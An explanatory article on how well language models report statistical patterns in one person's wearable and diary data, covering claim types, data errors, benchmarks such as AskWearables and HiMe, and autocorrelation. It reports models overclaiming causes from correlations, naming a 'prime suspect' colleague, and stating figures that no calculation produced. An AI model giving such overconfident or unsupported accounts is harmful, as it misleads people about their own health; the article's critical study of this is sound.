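# How honestly language models report statistical patterns in one person's data

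## One person's data and the claims a model can make about it

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can read a table of numbers and answer questions about it. Many people now use them to look for patterns in records of their own lives, such as sleep, daily steps, moods and headaches. The model replies with a *pattern report*, a written answer that might state an average, link two habits or explain a bad week. The statistical problems these reports raise are older than the models. Medical researchers have long run N-of-1 studies, which measure a single participant many times, and psychologists have long asked volunteers to keep mood diaries. A few weeks of one person's data will often contain patterns that arose by chance, because the measurements are noisy and each day tends to resemble the day before, and a model can describe these patterns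 as fluently as real ones.

### The data and the products that ask for it

Much of the data comes from wearables. A watch or ring can export steps, hours of sleep, resting heart rate and heart-rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats, which device makers treat as a sign of recovery). The export is a *daily log*, with one row per day and one column per measurement. Mood and symptom diaries add columns for things sensors can't record, usually as ratings on a short scale. Some people use experience sampling, in which a phone asks them several times a day how they feel and what they are doing, which produces several rows per day. Others upload journals or therapy notes. Free text is hard to analyze statistically because the model must decide what makes an entry "anxious" before it can count the anxious entries.

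Chopra, Juarez and colleagues (2025), in *Engagements with Generative AI and Personal Health Informatics*, observed 19 American self-trackers asking assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot about their own data. The participants recorded sleep, diet, exercise, menstrual cycles and mental health, some of them on paper. Only four had used generative AI for health or self-tracking before the study, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. Some enthusiasts have since gone much further. Shaywitz (2026), in *The Narrative Machine*, discusses "datamaxxers", who add calendars, emails, meeting transcripts and text messages to their wearable data. One of them, an engineer in India, gave Claude his calendar and heart-rate data and asked which colleague was causing him stress, and Claude named a "prime suspect".

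Companies now invite this kind of question. OpenAI began rolling out Health in ChatGPT to American users in July 2026, with connections to Apple Health and medical records. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, and suggested that users explore how sleep, activity and workouts relate to their routine. The feature reached Android phones in November, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026). Users can also receive a report of a pattern without asking. The help page *Health in ChatGPT* lists the detection of a new health trend in a user's Apple Health data among the reasons for an unprompted update.

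Google has replaced its Fitbit app with Google Health, which includes an AI Health Coach (Bhatia, 2026, *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*). The coach is a Premium feature that users can turn off (Persaud, 2026, *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?*). Anthropic's Claude can also read some wearable data. The5krunner (2026, *Apple Watch gets Claude*) tried it on the watch and found that it received data from COROS and Stryd, two makers of running devices, but never from the exercise app Strava. In September, Apple (2026) announced a redesigned Health app with AI-written summaries and recommendations, due later in the year. Hall (2026, *iOS 27.2 beta 4 no longer includes Apple's overhauled Health app*) reported in October that Apple had dropped the redesigned app from that test version of the iPhone's software.

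*A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier Google experiment, the Fitbit Insights explorer, worked. Google offered it to volunteers from October 2024 to February 2025, as part of a staged release to more than 13,000 users. It gave people summaries of their personal bests, trends, anomalies and correlations. The software first worked out which dates, measurements and calculations a question called for. It then ran the calculations, using newly generated code where necessary, and passed the results to a language model, which wrote the explanation. Because this design separates calculation from explanation, the explanation can go beyond the results even when the calculations are correct.

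### Four kinds of claim

How far a sentence may go depends on what kind of claim it makes. A pattern report can contain four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "You slept 6.8 hours on average." | Accurate records of the nights in question and correct arithmetic |
| Association | "Your mood tends to be higher on days when you spend longer outdoors." | Records of both things on the same days, and enough days to make chance a poor explanation |
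| Prediction | "Your mood tomorrow evening will probably be about 7." | Successful forecasts for days that played no part in finding the pattern |
| Cause | "Going outside lifts your mood." | Good reason to think that mood would have been lower had you stayed in |

A description covers only the recorded days, which makes it the safest of the four kinds of claim, though a model can still get it wrong by reading the wrong column or skipping missing nights. An association is harder to pin down because the same number can support a modest claim or a larger one. "In these 60 days the two columns rose and fell together" is still a description. "Your mood *tends* to be higher" is a claim about a lasting pattern in the person that should also appear in the next 60 days, so the analyst has to consider how often a log of this size would show such a link by chance.

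A predictive claim is judged by how well it predicts new cases. The usual check uses *held-out days*, which the analyst sets aside before searching for patterns and opens only to test what the search found. A useful predictor need not be a cause. For example, resting heart rate may rise the night before a person notices a cold, so the rise can help predict a bad day without causing it. A real cause may also be a poor predictor, because its effect may be tiny compared with everything else that affects a person's mood.

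A causal claim about a walk compares the evening after it with the same evening without the walk. The log records only one of these evenings, so something else has to substitute for the missing one. In an ordinary diary, the substitute is another day, which may also have been sunnier, or a Saturday. An experiment that assigns walks by coin toss gives a much better comparison, which is why causal claims need the most evidence.

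People do not separate descriptive questions from causal ones when they ask about their data. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) groups 1,370 real questions from Google Search, Gemini, the Fitbit forum and a prototype assistant by what the user wanted. One group, "personal data insights", includes a request for the user's average resting heart rate on days with a sleep score above 86, which a few lines of code can answer. It also includes "How did my steps impact my resting heart rate in the past month?" Both questions need two columns and a month of data, but the word "impact" presupposes a cause. A model that accepts the user's wording will answer a causal question with a correlation. It can easily make the same mistake when giving advice. Someone who asks what time to go to bed to improve a sleep score wants to know what a change would do, and past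 bedtimes alone seldom show that.

### Honesty as a match between claim and evidence

Here, a pattern report is honest to the extent that its sentences, and the impression they leave together, are as strong as the data can support and no stronger. This definition assumes nothing about a model's intentions. Dishonesty usually implies a intent to deceive, but nobody can tell from a sleep diary whether a language model is capable of that. Anyone can compare the report's sentences with the diary, and the same check works for a doctor's letter or a chart in an app. A report that omits a well-supported pattern, or hedges it too heavily, also fails to match the evidence.

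Checking each figure is therefore not enough, because a report can mislead even when all its figures are true. Suppose a model writes that you spent more than an hour outdoors before each of your three best evenings, and this matches your log. If you also spent more than an hour outdoors before your three worst evenings, the statement is no evidence that time outdoors is related to your mood, but you will very likely take it as evidence.

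A model can report two figures correctly and still claim a link between them that they don't support. Heydari and colleagues illustrate their system with a conversation in which a user asks about their biggest sleep problem. The reply gives a deep-sleep share of 12.7%, against a recommended 20–25%, and an average readiness score (a device maker's rating of how well the body has recovered) of 48.9, against an ideal of 70–100. It then adds that the two "are likely related". These averages don't show whether deep sleep and readiness move together in this person, because both could be low all month while the daily values varied independently. Testing the link would require checking whether readiness was lower after nights with less deep sleep.

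Even a night-by-night comparison might not help much here, because such scores may already include sleep. Apple, for example, calculates its new readiness score from recent activity, vital signs and a sleep score. A reported link between sleep and such a score may only reflect how the score is calculated.

Shaywitz argues that language models are best at this move from figures to story. A model gathers observations, interprets them and explains what happened, and it is hard to see where one step ends and the next begins. In the engineer's "prime suspect" example, every number could be right. His heart rate may have been higher in meetings with that colleague, but he may also have climbed a flight of stairs just before them. *Epistemic overreach* means giving an explanation that implies more than the data can justify, even if nothing in it is plainly false.

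Shaywitz also sees some good in the stories, because a personal account of a hard week may encourage someone to keep exercising, whether or not the data contain a real discovery. He would also like models to help people weigh several readings of an experience. The point about motivation is fair, but it is a weak excuse for overclaiming. He recounts an experiment in which Apple Watch wearers saw falsely low step counts. They felt worse and ate worse, and their blood pressure and heart rates rose, although the amount they walked had barely changed. A wrong explanation may have similar effects. It could also contaminate the data. A person who has read that walks improve their mood may start to rate evenings after walks more generously, and the next export will seem to confirm the report.

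### A 60-day log

To follow one claim through every check, imagine a person who logs 12 variables daily for 60 days: hours of sleep, bedtime, resting heart rate, heart-rate variability, steps, minutes of exercise, minutes outdoors, cups of coffee, alcoholic drinks, hours of screen use, headache severity and evening mood. The person uploads the table and asks a model what patterns it contains. Among other patterns, the model finds a correlation of 0.35 between minutes outdoors and evening mood.

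A *correlation* (*r*) measures how closely two columns follow a straight-line relation. The calculation converts each day's value to its distance above or below its column's average, in standard deviations (the column's typical spread), then multiplies the two distances for each day and averages the products. The result ranges from −1, where one column rises in exact proportion as the other falls, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where both rise and fall in exact proportion.

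A correlation of 0.35 is modest. If both columns are roughly bell-shaped, time outdoors and mood will fall on the same side of their averages on about 37 of the 60 days, compared with about 30 if the columns were unrelated. On the other 23 days, the person either got out more than usual and felt worse than usual, or stayed in and felt better. Knowing the minutes outdoors would reduce the typical error in predicting that evening's mood by only about 6%.

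Could a correlation of this size be luck? The standard tool is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the two things were in truth unrelated. For a correlation one first computes

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = 0.35\sqrt{\frac{58}{0.8775}} \approx 2.85,$$

where *n* is the number of days, and then looks up how often unrelated data would give a *t* that large in either direction. The answer is about 0.006. Out of 1,000 such logs with no real relation between the two columns, around six would show a correlation this strong. Many researchers treat anything below 0.05 as "statistically significant", so 0.006 looks impressive. It is easy to misread, though. It does not mean that the pattern has a 0.6% chance of being a fluke. That chance also depends on how plausible the link was to begin with and on how many other links the model examined.

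A *confidence interval* adds a range to the single figure. Analysts compute a 95% interval by a method that, over many repeated logs, would capture the true value 95% of the time. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so their errors are lopsided, and the usual method first stretches the scale with a logarithm:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \approx 0.365.$$

On the new scale, the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or about 0.132. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval from about 0.11 to 0.55. A correlation of 0.11 would be almost no help in predicting the person's evening from time outdoors, while 0.55 would be among the stronger correlations anybody is likely to find in a mood diary.

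Both calculations assume that nobody examined any other pair of columns, although the log has 12 columns, and that the 60 days are independent, although a low mood on Tuesday often lasts into Wednesday.

A careless report would reduce all this to "Going outside lifts your mood." That sentence is friendly and easy to act on, but it presents an association as a cause and omits the link's size and uncertainty, and the reader would have no way to tell from it. The claim may still be true. The following steps test it, starting with the figures, because a correlation of 0.35 is worth interpreting only if the model read the log correctly.

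## Getting the figures right before looking for patterns

A correlation compares two columns row by row, so it makes sense only if each row describes one day and each column measures the same thing throughout. Exports from phones and watches often meet neither condition. Suppose that in the 60-day log, a watch supplies the sleep, heart, step and exercise columns, a phone supplies screen time, and the person types in the rest, including minutes outdoors and evening mood. Each of these sources can introduce errors, and some of those errors can produce a correlation close to 0.35 on their own.

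### Duplicates, dates and devices

Someone who wears a watch and carries a phone has two step counts for the same walk. In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) put overlapping counts like these in the record of a synthetic person who had walked 7,409 steps one day. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, added the two counts and answered 11,405. Double counting can distort patterns as well as totals. People tend to carry their phones when they go out, so double counting inflates the step count most on days away from home and exaggerates any link between steps and time outdoors. The remedy is to use data from only one device for each measurement each day.

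The boundaries of a day need checking too. Many systems store times in universal time (UTC), and midnight UTC falls at 4 or 5 in the afternoon in Los Angeles. If a model splits days at that point, an evening walk moves into the next day's row, away from that evening's mood rating. Flights and clock changes shift the boundary again. A night's sleep from Monday to Tuesday could go under either date. Filing it under Tuesday pairs it with the mood of the day after, while filing it under Monday pairs it with the mood of the day before, in which case a report that "sleep improves your mood" might describe good moods that led to better sleep.

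Readings from a new device can look like a change in the person. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked ChatGPT to chart ten years of heart data and saw big swings in resting heart rate with each new Apple Watch. ChatGPT treated the swings as a health signal. Such a jump also correlates with anything else that changed at about the same time. Suppose someone has two months of data and switches at the start of the second month to a watch that reads one standard deviation lower. If their mood also rises by one standard deviation that month because spring has arrived, the two columns will show a correlation of about −0.2 even if heart rate and mood are unrelated.

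Some entries are plain mistakes. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a health record with a resting heart rate of 220 beats per minute, which is implausible for any adult. One such entry can create a false pattern. Suppose time outdoors averages 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of 30, and has no relation to mood. On one very good evening, with mood two standard deviations above average, the person types 600 instead of 60. That row alone produces a correlation of about 0.23 across the whole log. Replacing each value with its rank, as *Spearman's correlation* does, cuts this to about 0.05. Ordinary random error usually weakens a correlation instead. If random error made up a fifth of the variation in minutes outdoors and three tenths of the variation in mood ratings, a true correlation of 0.47 would appear as 0.35.

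### Measurements and estimates

Much of what a smartwatch reports is an estimate. Its sensors detect movement and light reflected by the skin, and the manufacturer's formulas turn these signals into sleep stages, calories or aerobic fitness. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (Lepley, Davis and colleagues, 2026) finds better support for using watches to follow some trends within one person than for relying on exact values or comparing devices. This is fairly encouraging for someone keeping a daily log, as long as the device and its formulas stay the same.

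*Linking Attainment of Wearable-Derived Sleep and Physical Activity Recommendations with Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* describes the WHOOP band, whose heart rate readings agree with an electrocardiogram 99% of the time. The band's sleep score gained new components for consistency, efficiency and stress in mid-April 2025, so a log that spans that change could show a shift in the score even if the wearer's sleep stayed the same. WHOOP also recommends more exertion on days when its recovery score is high. Following this advice creates a correlation between recovery and exertion, which a model reading the log may report as a discovery about the wearer's body.

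Other scores are just as hard to interpret. According to *Personalized Machine Learning Intervention to Improve Sleep Quality Using Wearable Technology*, Samsung's composite sleep score has not been validated against laboratory sleep recordings, although its components have some validation. *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training* criticizes readiness and recovery scores more broadly, because their makers mostly keep the weightings secret. Hours of sleep are therefore a better column to analyze than a sleep score. Even simpler outputs can mislead if a model relies on them too heavily. ChatGPT's assessment of the columnist's health emphasized heart-rate variability, which the cardiologist Eric Topol told The Philadelphia Inquirer was too fuzzy to be the "main driver". Claude gave the columnist's estimated aerobic fitness a D+ without questioning the estimate enough.

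### Days that go missing

Some gaps are easy to mistake for data. A watch left in a drawer may record a very low step count instead of a blank. *From data to action* (Malaikah, 2026) lists periods when nobody wore the device as a recurring problem for practitioners who interpret these records. Gaps in a diary are harder to interpret, because people often skip entries for reasons connected with what the diary measures. In *Acceptability and Feasibility of a Smartphone-Based Real-Time Assessment of Suicide*, one participant described swiping notifications away by reflex when in a bad mood. Another skipped the last day of the study because it was the anniversary of a loved one's death.

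Such gaps can create an association or hide one. The table below splits the 60 days into 30 with a lot of time outdoors and 30 with little, and labels each evening's mood good or low. In the first half, time outdoors makes no overall difference to mood, but long outings sometimes leave the person tired and low, and on 12 of those evenings they go to bed without opening the diary. In the second half, time outdoors is associated with better evenings, but on 15 low days at home the person feels unable to write in the diary.

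| | Outdoor days: good / low | Indoor days: good / low | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link, all 60 days | 15 / 15 | 15 / 15 | 0 |
| No link, 12 days missing | 15 / 3 | 15 / 15 | 0.33 |
| Real link, all 60 days | 20 / 10 | 10 / 20 | 0.33 |
| Real link, 15 days missing | 20 / 10 | 10 / 5 | 0 |

A model that receives only the recorded days can calculate the second and fourth correlations correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The error comes from gaps that depend on both mood and time outdoors. If the person skipped low evenings equally often after both kinds of day, no false link would appear, though the average mood would be too high.

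How often low mood causes gaps is less clear than the anecdotes suggest. *Ecological Assessment of Transdiagnostic Clinical Symptoms in Serious Mental Illness* found that people answered daily surveys slightly more often when their depressive symptoms were above their own average. In *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, a seven-day study of people starting psychotherapy, earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict missed answers, but that test could not show how people felt when they missed one. There is better evidence that people tire of the diary itself. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, response rates fell from 91% to 68% over 21 days, and participants missed morning prompts a little more often than later ones.

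A model shouldn't assume that missing mood ratings are harmless, or that they all fall on bad days. It can check the data from the person's watch, which usually keeps recording when the diary stops. If the person slept or walked less on the days without a rating, their mood probably differed on those days too. A report should also say how many days each figure is based on.

### Reading the table, writing code and calling fixed tools

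A language model can calculate a figure from the log in three ways. The simplest is to read the table as text and answer directly. With 60 rows and 12 columns, that means keeping track of 720 values and doing long sums without a calculator. Early results were poor. Englhardt, Ma and colleagues found in *From Classification to Clinical Insights* that GPT-4 referred to the numbers in phone and wearable data correctly only 75% of the time, not counting errors of interpretation.

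The second way is to have the model write a short program and run it. *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights Using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example for wearable data, Google's Personal Health Insights Agent. The agent used Gemini Ultra 1.0 in a loop: it planned a step, ran code or searched the web, read the result and planned again. The researchers tested it on 4,000 questions with a single right answer, such as the average step count over the last seven days, about four synthetic wearers whose records had realistic gaps. The agent answered 84% correctly. The same model scored 74% when it had to write its code in one attempt and 22% when it answered directly from the table as text. Most of the improvement came from running code, and the loop added more by letting the model detect its errors. About 19% of the agent's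 coded answers included a program that failed, compared with 40% for the single attempt.

Its successor, the data science agent in Google's Personal Health Agent, writes a full analysis plan before any code, specifying the time frame, columns, data cleaning and statistical test. Heydari and colleagues compared the agent with its underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, working without this structure. An automatic grader, which they had checked against human data scientists, gave the agent's plans 75.6% and the plain model's 53.7%. The gap was widest on checking that there were enough data, where the agent scored 66.5% and the plain model 5.3%. The plain model usually chose a reasonable statistical test, scoring 81.3%, which was not significantly different from the agent's score. The agent's code passed more of the 173 expert-written tests (75.5% against 58.4%) and had a lower rate of data-handling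 mistakes (11.0% against 25.4%).

Even correct code will produce a misleading average if the data contain an error, such as a mistaken heart rate of 220. Gu and colleagues took clean tables and added missing values, impossible values and contradictions to at most a tenth of the rows. They then asked questions that a model could answer correctly only by handling these flaws. OpenAI's o4-mini, running code, answered every question correctly on the clean tables, but its performance dropped by 59% on the flawed ones.

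A model may also state a number that no calculation produced. In *HiMe*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a health agent with software that compares each number in a reply with the database query behind it. They tried different models in the agent, and most of the stronger ones almost never gave a figure without a query or calculation to back it. Gemma-4-26b, a mid-sized model, gave unsupported figures 26% of the time, and the smallest model did so 47% of the time.

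### AskWearables and its fixed calculations

The third way is to have code do the calculation instead of the model. AskWearables, the system that Kodathala and colleagues describe, sits between an assistant and the person's record. When the assistant sends a question, a second language model, which never sees the data, translates it into a structured request that specifies a measurement, a range of dates and one of eight operations, such as an average, a trend or a correlation. Tested code then runs the operation and returns a short answer with warnings, for example that three of the seven days have no step data. The design also limits how much personal data reaches the assistant.

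Its rules deal with many of the problems above. It divides the record into days by the person's local time, assigns sleep to the date of waking, never fills gaps with guesses and excludes days with under 60% of the expected readings from its baselines. A *personal baseline* is the median and the middle half of values from the last 28 valid days on the same device, and it needs at least 14 such days. After a change of watch on day 31 of the log, the person would have no baseline for at least two weeks. Values inside the middle half count as usual, and those outside it are labelled slightly, moderately or far above or below usual. By definition, about half of all ordinary days fall outside the middle half. With bell-shaped data, about 18% of ordinary days would be labelled moderately or far from usual.

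Nine models answered 100 questions about ten synthetic people with 45 days of data each. Most of the records contained one trap, such as duplicate steps, missing days or a new watch, and the true answers were known because the data was generated. Each model was tested in three setups. Accuracy across the nine models was 83% with the full export in the prompt (*raw context*), 82% with tools that fetched whatever the model requested, and 97% with AskWearables.

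The 14-point advantage over raw context (95% interval 10 to 18) shrinks to about 7 points when two problems are excluded. Some models ran out of output space while working through the long export, and the scoring for one question, about a four-week trend in heart-rate variability, matched AskWearables' own rule. Most of the gain came from weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 63% to 98%, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had already scored 96% and 98% from the raw export. The best current models can evidently read a table of this size well enough for simple questions, which was far from true in 2024. The study also does not prove that fixed code caused the gain, because AskWearables added a second model and told the assistant to rely on its numbers.

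Five questions could not be answered because some days of data were missing. The models reported this in 41 of 45 attempts with AskWearables and 31 of 45 with raw context. A warning about missing data did not always prevent errors. Llama 3.3 received a weekly total of 29,680 steps with a note that it covered four of seven days and that the true total was unknown, but it still reported 29,680. Raw context did better on real Fitbit records, where six downloadable models identified a question as unanswerable in 12 of 48 attempts, compared with 3 of 48 with AskWearables.

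The models also answered questions from the Personal Health Insights Agent study. With AskWearables, they declined 84% of the questions that its eight operations could not handle, compared with 48% with raw context. This is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because 26 of those 60 questions asked for things like medians, which a model could work out from the export, and a correct answer counted as a failure. On the questions AskWearables could handle, its accuracy was 50%, compared with 56% for raw context. It often returned a yes or no when the question asked how many days met a condition. After two rounds of changes, it matched raw context on fresh questions, at 55% each for the six downloadable models, but only when the questions were scored as worded. Scored against the benchmark's own answers, it got 40% and raw context got 47%. Those answers treat "the last seven days" as eight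 days and count time in bed as sleep, so a model can calculate correctly and still be marked wrong. A pattern report can avoid some of this confusion by stating its dates and definitions.

### Why correct arithmetic does not make a pattern real

AskWearables reports a trend only if it passes a statistical test. The code fits a straight line to the daily values and computes

$$t = \frac{b}{\mathrm{SE}(b)},$$

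where *b* is the slope of the line and SE(*b*) is the typical size of a slope that chance alone would produce. If *t* lies between −2.5 and 2.5, the system calls the measurement steady. This is a sensible guard against seeing trends in noise. In 28 independent days with no real trend, *t* would pass the threshold only about 2% of the time.

In real data, however, each day tends to resemble the one before. Kodathala and colleagues do not describe correcting for this autocorrelation in either the trend test or the correlation. If neighboring days had a correlation of 0.5, the same rule would report a trend in roughly 15% of records that had none. The system computes Spearman rank correlations and can shift one column by a few days to look for delayed effects. None of the 100 questions required a correlation, so the 97% accuracy does not show how well the system would judge the link between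 time outdoors and mood.

A model that answers numerical questions correctly can still misinterpret the data. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 94% of single-number questions correctly. When it had to summarize a person's fatigue, readiness and stress from wearable data alone, it scored 14.6% against what the person had reported. The best model scored 46% on that task.

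Suppose the 60-day log passes every check, with the same watch throughout, no missing evenings and no typing errors. The correlation between minutes outdoors and mood is still 0.35. Any competent program will calculate that figure, and it correctly describes those 60 days. But two unrelated columns can also have a correlation of 0.35 by chance, and how likely that is depends on how much independent information the 60 days contain.

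## Working out how much evidence a short daily log contains

The *p*-value of 0.006 for time outdoors and mood assumes 60 independent days. But a cold or an argument can lower mood several evenings in a row, and a wet week can keep someone mostly indoors. If the low spell and the wet week overlap, the log gains five or six days that seem to link staying in with feeling worse, all from one coincidence.

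*Autocorrelation* is the tendency of a measurement to resemble the one before it. An analyst measures it by correlating a column with a copy of itself shifted by one day, and the result is written φ. If φ is 0.6 and today's mood is one standard deviation above average, the best guess is 0.6 standard deviations above average for tomorrow, 0.36 for the day after and almost zero for a week from today. This assumes first-order dependence, the simplest kind, in which the past matters only through the day before.

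### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent days that would carry as much information as the recorded days, which are not independent. For a correlation, it can be derived from the calculation, which averages one product per day. Chance highs and lows tend to cancel out more slowly when neighboring products resemble each other than when the products are independent, so the average tends to be further from the true value.

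If time outdoors and mood are unrelated, the products on neighboring days have a correlation of φ<sub>x</sub>φ<sub>y</sub>, products two days apart have a correlation of (φ<sub>x</sub>φ<sub>y</sub>)², and so on. Writing *a* for φ<sub>x</sub>φ<sub>y</sub>, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1 + 2(a + a^2 + a^3 + \dots) = \frac{1+a}{1-a}.$$

Dividing the number of days by this factor gives the effective sample size:

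$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\varphi_x\varphi_y}{1+\varphi_x\varphi_y}.$$

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* describes this as one of the oldest corrections for the problem and also gives more general versions that use the autocorrelation at every lag. If both columns in the log have an autocorrelation of 0.6, then *a* is 0.36, the factor is 2.125, and the 60 days count as about 28. The table repeats the earlier calculations for *r* = 0.35 with the effective number of days in place of 60. Its last column shows how often the ordinary test, set to allow 5% false positives, would flag a correlation between two unrelated columns.

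| Autocorrelation of both columns | Effective days | *p*-value | 95% interval | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.006 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 55 | 0.009 | 0.09 to 0.56 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 43 | 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.59 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 28 | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.64 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 13 | 0.24 | −0.25 to 0.76 | 36% |

At 0.6, the link is no longer significant at the usual threshold, but it could still be real because most of the interval is above zero. The interval is more approximate than the *p*-value because the formula assumes a true correlation of zero.

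An autocorrelation of 0.6 is fairly high. *Time series analysis for psychological research* (Jebb, Tay and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 44 behavioral studies in which 80% of 248 autocorrelations were between 0.1 and 0.49, so the middle rows of the table may be closer to most people's logs. The loss also depends on the autocorrelations of both columns in the log. If mood has an autocorrelation of 0.6 but time outdoors varies independently from day to day, the product of the two autocorrelations is zero and all 60 days count.

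The analyst has to estimate φ from the same short log. With a true value of 0.6, estimates from 60 days will mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.8, so the estimated effective number of days could range from 13 to 43. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a method that avoids the first-order assumption by using every lag, but its estimate of the correlation's variance can be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. The usual remedy is to substitute the variance for independent data, which removes the correction. A model that runs such code should report when this substitution occurs.

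Fewer effective days also make real links harder to find. If the true correlation were 0.35, a valid test would detect it in about 79% of logs with 60 independent days, but in only about 45% of logs with 28 effective days. Returning to 79% would take about 128 days of recording. With 28 effective days, a correlation must exceed 0.37 to reach significance, so weaker links that pass the test will look stronger than they are. For example, a true correlation of 0.2 is significant only in logs where the measured correlation is nearly twice that.

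### Comparing one stretch of days with another

Autocorrelation is a bigger problem when a report compares two long stretches, as in "your mood was better in the second month". The label "first month" or "second month" changes only once, so it is almost perfectly autocorrelated. If mood has an autocorrelation of 0.6, an ordinary *t*-test on the two 30-day averages will find a significant difference nearly a third of the time when nothing has changed. The same problem arises when someone starts taking magnesium on day 31 and asks whether it helped.

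In *Accommodating Serial Correlation and Sequential Design Elements in Personalized Studies*, Schork (2022) simulated 10,000 N-of-1 trials at each strength of autocorrelation, with 40 measurements on each of two treatments that did not differ, and analyzed them as if the measurements were independent. False positives generally became more common as positive autocorrelation increased. Adding a gap between treatments made them more common still, because the measurements had more time to drift apart. For a daily log, this suggests that comparing March with June is more likely to produce a false positive than comparing March with April.

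Correcting for autocorrelation can change a treatment decision. Tang and Landes (2020), in *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation*, developed versions of the *t*-test that allow for autocorrelation and applied them to old trials of amitriptyline for fibromyalgia. In the original trials, patients generally continued the drug if the *p*-value was 0.15 or lower. The correction raised one patient's *p*-value from about 0.05 to 0.17, which would have reversed the decision to continue. Another patient's results tended to alternate between better and worse, and the correction lowered the *p*-value from 0.10 to 0.02.

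These patients had only four to six pairs of treatment periods each, too few to estimate autocorrelation well. Tang and Landes found that when autocorrelation was strong, their tests for a difference in averages needed between 30 and 50 observations to bring the false positive rate close to the intended 5%.

### Trends

The formula for effective sample size also assumes that both columns are *stationary*, meaning that their average, spread and autocorrelation stay the same throughout. Two columns that each rise over the two months will be correlated even if they are unrelated.

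Suppose the log runs from early March to the end of April. Time outdoors rises steadily from 30 to 90 minutes a day as the evenings get lighter, with daily scatter of 24 minutes around the trend. Mood rises by 2.5 points because a dispute at work is slowly being settled, with daily scatter of one point. The daily ups and downs around the two trends are unrelated, but the two columns still have a correlation of about 0.34, almost the same as in the example. Correcting for first-order autocorrelation hardly helps, because the *p*-value is still only about 0.02. A model could truthfully report that both columns rose, but it would be wrong to add that the person feels better on days with more time outdoors.

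The statistician Udny Yule described such "nonsense-correlations" in 1926. His best-known example was a correlation of 0.95 between the share of English marriages held in the Church of England and the death rate, both of which fell over several decades. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold showed that these correlations can arise without steady trends. They generated pairs of unrelated *random walks*, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. The ordinary test gave a significant result about three quarters of the time. A random walk has an autocorrelation of 1, and the formula then gives an effective sample size of zero. Body weight can behave somewhat like this, since today's weight is mostly yesterday's plus a small change.

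### Repairs and their costs

*Differencing* replaces each value with its change since the day before, so the analysis tests whether mood rises on days when time outdoors rises. This turns a steady trend into a constant and a random walk into independent steps, so it would remove the false link in the spring example. But it also discards any real link between slow movements, such as a gradual improvement in mood as someone gets out more. Each missing day now removes two changes instead of one value.

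Differencing can also be overdone. Jebb and colleagues point out that it reduces the variance of a column with a trend but increases the variance of one that didn't need it, so an analyst can check by comparing the variance before and after. If the original days were independent, the 59 changes carry only about as much information as 39 independent days.

*Detrending* fits a straight line to each column and correlates the departures from those lines. This works well if the trends are straight. Jebb and colleagues fitted a straight line to 90 months of Google searches for jobs. It explained 67% of the variance, but the departures still fell until about 2007 and then rose. Detrending works less well on a random walk, because the apparent trend has no fixed shape and fitting a line to it can create a spurious relation. Like differencing, detrending removes a slow effect along with a slow coincidence,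 and 60 days of data usually contain too little information to tell them apart.

An *autoregressive model* keeps the daily values and adds yesterday's mood as a predictor:

$$\text{mood}_t = c + \varphi\,\text{mood}_{t-1} + \beta\,\text{outdoors}_t + \text{error}_t.$$

The coefficient β then describes whether mood on days with more time outdoors is better than the previous day's mood would suggest. If the dependence is first-order, the remaining errors are close to independent and the usual test works. A trend and a weekly rhythm each need their own terms, and each added term leaves less data for estimating the others. Jebb and colleagues note that many time-series models need at least 50 observations, so a 60-day log is barely long enough even for a simple one.

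Another approach is to run an ordinary regression but widen its margin of error to allow for autocorrelation, usually with the Newey–West method. Schork found that this made tests of a treatment more reliable but could not restore the statistical power lost to autocorrelation.

*Block shuffling* uses the person's own log to estimate how often a correlation of 0.35 would appear in *null data*, data with no real relation between the columns. The analyst cuts the mood column into weeks, shuffles the weeks, recalculates the correlation with the unshuffled time outdoors, and repeats this a few thousand times. Shuffling whole weeks keeps any difference between weekdays and weekends and most of the autocorrelation, which shuffling single days would destroy. The method needs no formula for the dependence. However, 60 days contain only eight full weeks, and the result can change with the length of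 the blocks. The method also fails when both columns have trends, because shuffling breaks up the trend in mood and makes the original correlation look unusual.

A sensible report on the example would plot both columns first. If neither drifts, it could give the correlation with the corrected *p*-value. If both do, it could give the correlation with and without the trend removed and explain that the two results measure different things.

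### Models with many variables

A language model asked for "patterns" may try to analyze all 12 columns at once. Psychologists do something similar with *person-specific networks*, diagrams in which arrows show which of a person's moods or symptoms predict others. Most are built with a vector autoregressive model, which predicts each variable today from every variable yesterday. A clinician might read an arrow from sadness to poor sleep as a hint about what to treat.

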